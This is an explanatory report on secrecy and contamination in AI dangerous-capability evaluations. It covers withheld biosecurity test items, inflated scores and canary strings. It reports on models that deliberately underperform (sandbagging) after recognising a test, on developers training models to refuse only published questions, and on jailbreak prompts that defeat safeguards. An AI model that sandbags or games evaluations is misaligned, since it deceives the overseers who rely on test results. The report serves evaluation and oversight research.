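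Leaking the answers to the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, would be more dangerous. The questions are about fixing problems with laboratory experiments, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find with a web search. According to Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. An answer key would put into writing a kind of knowledge that specialists often learn from experience or from one another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study that used this test among others, required its participants to agree not to share the questions.

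Researchers don't always explain their secrecy so well. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and accept legitimate ones in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They released two of their 107 tasks, and the only reason they gave for withholding the rest was "accepted biosecurity research practice". There is a good argument for withholding the 46 tasks that conceal a hazard, since they might show people how to get a dangerous request past a model's safeguards. The other 61 are adapted from published research, and each cites a paper it would have been relevant to. The danger of publishing these is not obvious, though withholding them may still be justified to prevent contamination.

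Researchers also differ over which part of a test to hide. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, made its software and the scores on individual items public but restricted the sensitive prompts and the models' responses.

| Test | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | About 4,000 questions with answers | Questions that experts flagged, including 122 in biology | Sensitive information |
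| Bacterial weapons framework, by Ackerman and colleagues | Categories, elements and samples | Ordered list of 117 tasks | Could serve as a plan for an attack |
| ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | Task descriptions and scores | Prompt for the most sensitive task | Attention hazard |
| Safety Gap Toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues | 1,111 harmful requests | Answers | Information hazard |
| FUSE, by Jin and colleagues | Software and scores on individual items | Sensitive prompts and responses | Dual use |
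| BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues | Two example tasks | The other 105 tasks | Usual practice in biosecurity |

### What a reader could get elsewhere

The simplest objection to this secrecy is that much of the material is already public. Ackerman and colleagues agree that the open web and the scientific literature contain a great deal about biological weapons. Bostrom thought that repeating public information can still cause harm by directing people's attention to it. His argument is weak for a multiple-choice question taken from a textbook, which is one fact among millions, but much stronger for an ordered list of tasks that ten experts have compiled. The objection hardly applies to the Virology Capabilities Test, because its writers tried to choose information that is not public.

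A newer objection to hiding prompts is that an attacker can ask a capable model for help. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on ABC-Bench and report that all eight outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. On the task with the secret prompt, though, three models refused every request and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the comparison depends on the other four. Two of those, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, can be downloaded by anybody, and they averaged 0.57 and 0.44, while the human experts averaged 0.22. The test probably understated the experts' ability, because only 13 attempted the task and it required them to write code when many would normally have used other tools. Even so, hiding a prompt protects less when a free model can do the task, and newer models are even more capable.

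But the models did worst on that same task, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of any published method for it. That explanation doesn't quite fit their defense of publication elsewhere in the paper, where they say their tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. If models are weakest where the literature is thin, expert answers on those subjects are the hardest for an attacker to get elsewhere.

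Safeguards do not fully answer the objection either. Across 16 combinations of model and software, Wintermute and colleagues found that refusal rates on tasks with a concealed hazard ranged from 1% to 62%. Most combinations refused legitimate research more often than concealed hazards, apparently because the filters reacted to alarming words. The study recorded whether models tried to answer but did not check whether their answers would have worked.

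Better models weaken the case for hiding questions more than the case for hiding answers. A strong model can already suggest which steps in a project are difficult, so a list of questions adds less than it once did. But a novice cannot easily tell a correct answer from a wrong answer stated confidently. An answer key checked by experts would help with this, and the novice could also use it to judge which model to trust on the subject. The key could therefore stay useful even when models can produce most of the answers in it.

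All of this concerns text, which is only part of what an attacker needs. According to Epoch AI, sceptics doubt that language models make biological weapons much easier to build because the work requires hands-on skill, as well as laboratories and equipment that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Both reasons apply equally to a leaked test. Epoch AI thought that they might be overstated but that existing evaluations could not rule them out.

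None of these papers measures whether people who have seen a test do better at a harmful project than people who have not. Researchers already compare novices who have an AI model with novices who don't. They could run a similar study on a list of questions, using a harmless project of comparable difficulty. Until somebody does, the case for secrecy on harm grounds rests mostly on expert judgement and on how bad the worst outcome would be. That seems enough to justify withholding expert answers and ordered task lists in biology, where a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, but it does not justify withholding every question that mentions a virus.

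### When secrecy covers too much

Bostrom himself warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. He added that clumsy attempts to suppress a secret can draw attention to it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

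Epoch AI accepts that companies may leave some details out of reports on their own biology tests because they could help an attacker, but considers this "unlikely to be the full story", because the reports also omit details that could not. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon, it treated a score five times that of people using only the internet as a sign of significant extra risk. Those people had scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Readers could not tell what this meant because the company did not give the range of possible scores, which would not have helped an attacker.

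Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Meta's public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, which said that it had not detected a meaningful improvement in malicious users' abilities. They accept that security may justify some secrecy, and propose that companies give government institutes the full methods and results when they cannot publish them. This is a sensible rule for companies, but it doesn't settle what AISI should do with its own tests, since AISI is one of the institutes that would receive the information.

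A tester can explain what a score is supposed to show without revealing anything dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording that does this without giving any of the test questions. The sample describes the kind of attacker the test is about, including their education and budget, and explains why a certain ability would be worrying. It then says that the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong.

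### Chemistry, cyber and autonomy

The argument from harm is strongest in biology, because a pathogen that spreads can kill far more people than the attacker could reach directly. For this reason, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that evaluators focus on pandemic-level risks first. Chemical weapons don't reproduce, and an attacker has to buy the materials and make the substance without alerting the authorities. But detailed instructions could still help somebody kill many people, and the experts who reviewed WMDP found enough sensitive material in chemistry to give it the same extra checks as biology.

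Most cyber tests are less dangerous to publish. The practice machine in a capture-the-flag task exists only for the exercise, so someone who reads the solution learns how to break into that machine and perhaps a technique that security courses already teach. Li and colleagues did not give their cyber questions the second round of expert checks, and warned that removing security knowledge from models could harm defenders as much as attackers. Publication also helps defenders in a way that is rare in biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

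Some cyber material should be kept secret because of the harm it could do. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it can take skilled people years, but much less skilled people can use the code once somebody has packaged it. A test whose solution contained working attack code for real, unpatched software would give them that code. An agent might also discover a new flaw while attacking real software during a test, which would make the transcript dangerous even if the test itself was safe to publish. In both cases the tester could publish once the software's makers had fixed the flaw and users had installed the update. A network with deliberately planted weaknesses is less dangerous to publish, and the main reason to hide it is to keep models from learning the route through it.

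The argument that publication would help people cause harm is weaker still for tests of autonomy, which measure, for example, whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help. A competent system administrator already knows how to do most of the steps, so a human reader gains little from seeing the task. AISI requires a canary string in contributed autonomy tests, but the string does not stop people from reading them. Any harm from publishing such a test would more likely come from a developer training a model on the tasks and their solutions, which could make the model better at acting without permission.

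## Whether published tests inflate scores

Studies that compare exposed test questions with unexposed ones differ on how much publication inflates scores. One found scores up to 16 percentage points too high, while several others found little or no effect, especially for the strongest models.

### How exposure raises a score

Training contamination often happens by accident. Companies train language models on text from the web, and a test that somebody posts online can end up in the training data. The model learns to predict the test's questions and answers, and may later repeat an answer without working it out. Developers often delete training documents that share too many sequences of words with a known test (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*), but a translated or reworded copy can get past such a filter.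 Outsiders can check for contamination when the training data is open. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, for example, lists contamination rates for benchmarks across several open collections of text. Most leading companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it.

Search-time contamination doesn't involve training, so it can affect a model trained before the test existed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web in many steps before answering. While working on a clinical question, the agent came across the answer on the website Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

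Developers can teach to the test even if the model never sees the questions. If they know that a popular benchmark consists of school arithmetic, they can train a model on thousands of similar problems, or save several versions and release the one with the best score. This is fine if the model gets better at arithmetic in general.

These problems need different defences. Filtering the training data doesn't stop an agent from looking up an answer, and cutting off the web doesn't remove an answer that the model has memorised. Even when the questions are private, a developer can still practise on published sample questions and on the description of what the test covers.

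### Canary strings

A canary string, like the one AISI requires in contributed autonomy tests, is usually a long random sequence of characters very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) put one in the public files of *AgentHarm*, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests.

If a model can complete a test's canary string from the first few characters, some document containing the string was almost certainly in the training data. That document may have been a web page about canary strings rather than the test. A failure to complete the string is even less informative, because the model may have learned the questions from a copy without it.

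A canary string keeps a test out of training data only if developers search for it in all the data they collect or buy, and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders usually can't check whether they have done so. A developer who wanted to train on the test could use the string to find the test files.

Copies are a problem even for careful developers. Some creators put their test behind a login, but Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that anyone with access can upload it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that medical exam questions spread across exam preparation sites, forums and social media. Someone who pastes one question into a forum has no reason to include the canary string. The string also doesn't prevent search-time contamination unless the agent's search tool refuses to open pages that contain it.

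### The arithmetic of memorised answers

A simple model shows how much memorisation could matter. Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of a test's questions correctly if it had never seen any of them. It has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions, which are no easier or harder than the rest, and always gets those right. It answers the remaining 1 − c at its normal rate, so:

expected score = c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

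If the model's true accuracy is 40% and it has memorised a quarter of the test, then p = 0.40 and c = 0.25. The expected score is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55, which is 15 percentage points too high.

If a model with true accuracy p has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the test, its score is inflated by c(1 − p), because memorising an answer helps only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 90% that memorised a quarter of the test would gain only 2.5 percentage points. Memorisation therefore distorts scores most when a test is hard for the model. The formula overstates the effect if the memorised questions are mostly easy, or if the model doesn't always recall the answer.

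A tester can look for inflation by comparing scores on exposed questions with scores on a held-out set of equal difficulty. Some gap will appear by chance, and its typical size is the gap's standard error. A score s on n questions has a standard error equal to the square root of s(1 − s)/n. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of s(1 − s)/n for the two scores.

Suppose the model above scores 55% on 500 exposed questions and 40% on 100 held-out ones. The standard error of the gap is √(0.55 × 0.45/500 + 0.40 × 0.60/100), or about 0.054, so the 15-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Researchers usually treat a gap of more than 2 standard errors as reasonable evidence of a real difference. With only 25 held-out questions, the standard error rises to 0.10, so the same gap is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance.

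Adding exposed questions barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller, held-out set. With 25 held-out questions, the gap would stay near 1.5 standard errors even if the tester had a million exposed ones. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 5 points of inflation in a model with a true accuracy of 40%, would take about 800 questions in each set.

Better selection might reduce that number. AISI researchers have applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score. A small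 held-out set chosen this way could be more informative than a random one. But the tester would first have to run the private questions on many models to learn how difficult they were, and the questions could leak in the process.

The calculation also fails if the held-out questions are harder than the published ones, because even a model that has memorised nothing will then score lower on them. Most of the work in the studies below went into ruling out this difference in difficulty.

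### New questions written to match old ones

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned 1,205 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to test whether scores on the public set, GSM8k, were inflated. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answer.

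They then checked whether the sets were alike. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do more than recite answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

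Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the test no longer mattered. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected just one model from contamination.

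The lack of a drop fits the formula, because the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k. A model with a true accuracy of 95% could gain at most 5 points by memorising the whole test. The lack of a drop therefore doesn't show that the leading models had never seen the problems. It is also weak evidence of how much the same models might gain on a test they found difficult.

The study also separates training contamination from teaching to the test. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it saw during training, so Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to GSM8k's text with its drop in score on the new problems. The two had a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded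 each step of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this grader passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems. The Llemma models were an exception in the other direction. Their scores barely dropped even though their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems, so a little contamination doesn't always inflate a score.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, found larger effects on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote new questions to match part of its misconceptions section and called the result a retro-holdout, meaning a held-out set created after the original test is public. The new set had to pass four checks: it had to be as difficult as the original questions for models that predate TruthfulQA, similar to them in meaning by a statistical measure, indistinguishable from them to people, and indistinguishable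 from them to a trained classifier.

Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public TruthfulQA questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11 points for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5, so the leading commercial models had inflated scores too. This result may differ from GSM1k's because of the subject. Each TruthfulQA question is about a separate fact, so a model can't work out the answer by applying a general skill, as it can with arithmetic.

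However, the checks on the new questions were not very sensitive. One of the old models, Davinci-002, scored about 3 points differently on the two sets, give or take 8 points. The new questions could therefore have been several points harder and still passed. That would account for some of the smaller gaps but probably not for one of 16 points. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game evaluations unless there is meaningful oversight. Their data can't show this, because training on the test can produce the same gap whether it was deliberate or accidental.

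They also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale AI had published, and found that a classifier could tell them from GSM8k problems slightly more often than chance. The new problems may have been easier than the originals, since people solved them a little faster and some Claude models did better on them. If so, Zhang and colleagues slightly underestimated the inflation.

### Tests with a public and a private part

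Both of those studies used ordinary benchmarks. There is much less evidence for dangerous-capability evaluations. In an early example from May 2024, AISI compared models' performance on 95 public capture-the-flag tasks and its ten private ones. Of the public tasks, 83 came from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts. AISI reported that models "performed comparably" on the private tasks, and concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the models' results.

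With ten tasks, AISI could detect only a very large effect. If a model solves about half the tasks in each set, the standard error of the gap is about 17 points, so the model would have to score about 33 points lower on the private tasks for the difference to be statistically significant. AISI also didn't say how it matched the difficulty of the two sets. Its result is good evidence that models weren't solving the public tasks purely from memory, but it doesn't rule out inflation of 10 or 15 points.

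AgentHarm is larger, and its creators, from the company Gray Swan AI, AISI and other organisations, planned the comparison from the start. They wrote 110 harmful scenarios in areas such as fraud and cybercrime, and turned each into four tasks by varying the detail and adding hints. They set aside 10% of the tasks for development, published 60% as the main test and kept 30% private. To protect the private tasks, they ran them only on their own deployments of the models, which did not share inputs with the models' developers.

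They tested seven models on both parts before publication. The harm score is the average share of the grading criteria that a model meets on harmful tasks, so lower is better. These are the results for six of the models when the user simply asks for something harmful, without any trick to get around the model's safeguards:

| Model | Harm score, public | Harm score, private | Refusals, public | Refusals, private |
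|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 64.9% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 12.8% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 26.1% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

None of these models could have trained on the published test, but all four Claude models refused the public tasks 12 to 19 points more often than the private ones. If this gap had first appeared a year after publication, it would have looked like evidence that Anthropic had taught its models to refuse the public tasks. Some harm scores differed too. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a standard prompt designed to defeat safeguards, Claude 3 Opus scored 46% on the public tasks and 34% on the private ones.

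Chance may explain some of this, because the private part's 132 tasks come from only about 33 scenarios, and a model that refuses one version of a scenario will often refuse the others. The usual formula for the standard error assumes independent questions, so it would understate the role of chance here.

Scores from before publication give later testers a baseline. If a new model refuses the public tasks 20 points more often than the private ones, a tester can compare that gap with the 12 to 19 points for the older Claude models and conclude that exposure has probably added little. Without the baseline, the tester might attribute the entire gap to exposure.

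Haimes and colleagues recommend a similar approach for benchmarks in general. The creators would hold back part of the data, regularly compare scores on the two parts, and retire the test once they found significant inflation. Outsiders could then inspect most of the questions, and the approach suits any test whose content is harmless. But somebody has to keep running the comparison, and Haimes and colleagues note that no platform makes this easy.

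### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues studied search-time contamination by testing three web-searching agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of the pages was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. About 3.4% of questions were contaminated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. The rates were about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and between 2% and 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

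The agents did better on contaminated questions in Humanity's Last Exam, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. On GPQA they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. Such comparisons can mislead, because the questions for which an agent goes to Hugging Face may be harder or easier than the rest. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, and the rerun showed that one of the agents had benefited on GPQA as well.

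The effect on the overall score is small. If 3.4% of the questions are contaminated and accuracy on those rises by 15 points, the total rises by about half a point. Han and colleagues point out that even small differences can matter on Humanity's Last Exam, where two of OpenAI's models were only 2.2 points apart. They also tried agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. But answers can also appear on other websites, where this method would not detect them.

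Wang and colleagues looked for those other copies. They ran the Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks and distinguished between search results that linked to a suspicious site, pages that contained the question without the answer, and pages that contained both. Neither suspicious links nor pages with only the question reliably helped the agent. On two of the six benchmarks, it did worse on questions with suspicious links than on the others.

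Finding the answer itself made a large difference. On one benchmark, MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer, and 90% of the time one step later. The 8% figure is artificially low because the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

On MedMCQA, an older benchmark from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It scored about 95% on those and about 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its overall score by only about 2.5 points, because it would have got most of the leaked questions right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% even without web search, compared with 99% with it.

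Wang and colleagues put the maximum inflation at about 4%, on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This may be too high, because the agent found a leaked answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest would have to come from weaker kinds of leak, and their results give little reason to think those help. But their method for detecting leaked answers missed about one in six when they checked it against human judgement on one of the benchmarks, so there may have been a few more leaked answers.

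A tester can try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the test's release, but search engines' date filters don't work well. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, had models forecast events that had already happened, using only pages that the filters dated to before the outcome. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. One model's Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 without leaks. A perfect score is 0, and always giving a 50% chance would score 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

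Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. A closed collection is safer than blocking particular websites, but it changes what the test measures, since a real attacker would have the whole web. If the questions are private and new, a tester can allow web access and still measure how well the agent finds and uses information.

Old questions also become easier for reasons other than leaks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares BrowseComp, a public benchmark of questions that normally require a long web search, with 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, but no model reached 2% on the new questions. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new set, although people needed about the same effort for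 both.

That gap is much larger than any in the other studies, but it doesn't measure contamination. As *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges, a model can answer an old question from general knowledge even if it has never seen the test. Such knowledge spoils the result in a test of searching. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it may be what the tester wants to find, because a model that has learned virology from journals can help an attacker whether or not it looks anything up. Memorising an answer key, by contrast, doesn't help with problems outside the test.

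### When the developer wants a low score

All of the mechanisms above raise scores, and developers have a reason to let that happen on an ordinary benchmark. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score can mean extra safeguards, a delayed release or bad publicity, so a developer may prefer a low one. Accidental contamination then works against the developer's interest by making the model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is safer for the public than underestimating it, but it can waste effort on safeguards and make later warnings less believable.

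Deliberate distortion is more likely to lower the harm score than to raise it. A developer could train the model to refuse the published questions, or close variants of them, without making it refuse similar requests in general. This may be easier than training a model to score higher on a published test. Andriushchenko and colleagues think that memorising AgentHarm's public tasks would do little to help a model complete them, because each takes several steps and the grading is complex. But to get a low harm score, the model only has to recognise the request and refuse.

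If a model with true accuracy p refuses a fraction r of the questions it could otherwise have tried to answer, and these are of average difficulty, its expected score is p(1 − r). With p = 40% and r = 25%, the score falls to 30%. In a comparison of 500 exposed questions with 100 held-out ones, this 10-point drop would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is less clear than the earlier rise. A model that had memorised some questions and refused others might show no gap between the two sets.

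Testers can reduce the problem by measuring refusal separately from ability. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that requires similar steps, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate instead of ordering a fake one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% on the harmful public tasks and 82% on the harmless ones it didn't refuse, so its low harm score came from refusals, not a lack of ability. With the prompt designed to defeat safeguards, it scored 69% on the harmful tasks.

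AISI made a similar distinction in its May 2024 tests, grading whether a model complied with a harmful request separately from whether its answers were correct. Under AISI's attacks, the models complied with almost every request in its public and private sets at least once in five attempts. Any training on the public set had therefore not protected them against even simple attacks. In a 2026 evaluation, CAISI and AISI tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full abilities. Switching off these safeguards requires the developer's help, which a tester may not always get.

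A low score can also come from sandbagging, in which the model tries the task but deliberately does worse than it could. A developer might train it to do this, or the model might do it after recognising a test. Private questions expose sandbagging only if it is limited to questions the model already knows. A model that does badly on anything that looks like a weapons test will do equally badly on the public and private parts, and the similar scores will falsely suggest that it is not sandbagging.

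Statistical patterns in the answers may help show whether a model is failing questions on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item response theory can detect "naive sandbagging". For example, a model that deliberately fails questions at random will miss some easy ones while getting much harder ones right, which is unusual for a model of any ability. A more careful model could fail the hardest questions first, and its answers would look like those of a weaker model.

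Scores are often low simply because the tester stopped too soon. On a set of private cyber tasks, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who used the lower limit would have underestimated those agents, even if the agents were trying their best and had never seen the tasks. Reading transcripts can help separate these explanations, because a refusal looks different from an attempt that ran out of tokens. In the post *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI describes doing this for nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks.

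## How private tests leak when they are used

A tester examining a company's model usually has to send questions over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and return its answers. Even a question that AISI keeps in a restricted folder therefore reaches those servers when AISI tries it on a commercial model.

Agent tests send the company more than the question, because the model also has to receive what its tools return. During a long attempt at a cyber range, the company's servers gradually receive a description of the network, including any weaknesses the agent finds. The reference answers normally stay with the tester, whose own software does the scoring. But an automatic grader needs the expert-written guidance, so a tester who rented one from a company would send that company the answer key. The tester can avoid this by downloading a grader and running it on its own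 machines.

### What each side needs and hides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem. They define two sets of information for each side. The private set, P, is what that side knows and wants to hide from the other. The required set, R, is what it needs to learn from the other for the evaluation to work. If M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator, there is a privacy problem when P_M and R_E overlap, because the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. There is also one when P_E and R_M overlap, and the problem is mutual when both pairs overlap. Information here includes access to files, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances that what it says is true.

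| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact version, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator keeps to agreed limits and has good security |
| Evaluator | Questions, methods and metrics | The exact version under test, a version without safeguards, some knowledge of the training data, and sometimes the model's internal workings |

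The developer needs to know that nobody is misusing a model whose safeguards are off, and the obvious way to check is to monitor the traffic. That traffic contains the test questions, which the developer has no particular need to read.

Developers have some reason to worry. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyber-attack, and that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design. For evaluators who handle a company's confidential information, the paper suggests audit trails that record who connected and what they did. A similar record of a test being run would contain a copy of the test.

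Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues use the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The emission controls worked properly during the test and underperformed on the road. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it could supply a different version without having to detect the test. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would let evaluators compare the tested model with the released one without learning how either works.

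The developer has the stronger position in negotiating these terms because outside testing mostly depends on voluntary agreements, which the company can refuse. Evaluators also have little time to negotiate. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A law requiring outside testing would strengthen evaluators' position, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written one could leave the models themselves insecure.

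Some developers would say that this secrecy makes tests worse. After an early audit of one of its models by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer can share more information about the model without seeing the test, even if the evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew. That lost time seems acceptable when the question set was expensive to write, but less so when the evaluators have only a few days.

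### Promises not to log

Testers usually guard against leaks by contract. In a no-logging agreement, the company promises not to keep the tester's inputs or the model's outputs after the model answers. Some developers offer certain customers a similar option called zero data retention.

The wording of the agreement matters because a large online service may copy a request into error reports or abuse-detection systems as well as its main log, and the person who signs may not know about every copy. A promise not to store questions also doesn't prevent employees from looking at them as they arrive. A careful tester would ask the company to promise that it will not store the questions, let employees look at them, or train on them.

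An evaluator can check very little of this. It can read the contract, ask which systems handle the traffic and confirm the settings on its own account, but it can't inspect the servers. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether companies use zero retention for outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they had. They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee against logging, though secure enclaves may eventually offer stronger assurance than a company's promise.

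Canary strings don't help much here either. The string is usually in the test's files but not in the questions the harness sends to the model, so a company's logs could hold hundreds of questions without it. The string also wouldn't show whether employees had read the questions and written similar practice tasks.

Companies now have more reason to watch outside tests closely. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, including requests for internet access and conditions for stopping a test, according to the news site CyberScoop. A company would struggle to enforce a stopping condition without some view of what the agent is doing. A government tester that asks for no logging is therefore asking the company to give up a safety measure as well as a chance to learn about the test.

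The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, do not trust such promises to protect all their puzzles. They keep one set fully private and run a second unpublished set, which they call "semi-private", on commercial models. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private puzzles. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hiding questions from a company that hosts its own model, and quote the organisers' warning that the semi-private set "suffers from a risk of leakage". A leak from a company's servers would spoil only that set. The drawback is that the fully private puzzles are never used on the models that people most want to know about.

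OpenAI already had most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, so a logging agreement would not have prevented the dispute over the benchmark. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, said afterwards that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material, and that there was also a held-out set. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its word. The held-out set was more useful, because a model trained on the shared problems would probably do worse on the held-out ones. Even without training on the shared problems, a company could have learned from reading them what kind of mathematics to train its models on.

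Some testers can avoid the developer's servers, as AgentHarm did with its private tasks. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary, who would see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control over its model.

### What scores give away

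A developer can learn about a private test without seeing any of it, because each score shows whether the latest change to the model helped. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, the model will gradually fit those particular questions, partly because some of those changes raised the score by luck.

It helps to start with the case where nobody does this. Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from a large pool, and a model's true accuracy is the score it would get on the whole pool. For one model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the test score missing the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k models chosen in advance, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2ke^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

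worst error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ

With 100 questions and δ = 0.05, the worst error is about 0.14 for one model and 0.20 for fifty, so testing another 49 models adds only about 0.06. A tester could pick the best of the fifty scores and still be fairly confident that it was within 20 percentage points of the model's true score. With 400 questions, the worst error for fifty models falls to about 0.10.

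But this only works if the developers chose their models before seeing any scores. If a developer builds its second model in response to the first score, the second model depends on the test questions, and the formula has to cover every model the developer might have built. A test of 100 questions marked right or wrong has 101 possible scores, so there are 101 possible second models, 101² possible third models, and so on. For ten models built one after another, the bound rises from 0.17 to 0.48, which is nearly useless. If the tester reveals only whether each model passed a fixed threshold, there are two possibilities at each step, and the bound is 0.23. These are worst-case bounds, and the usual error would be much smaller.

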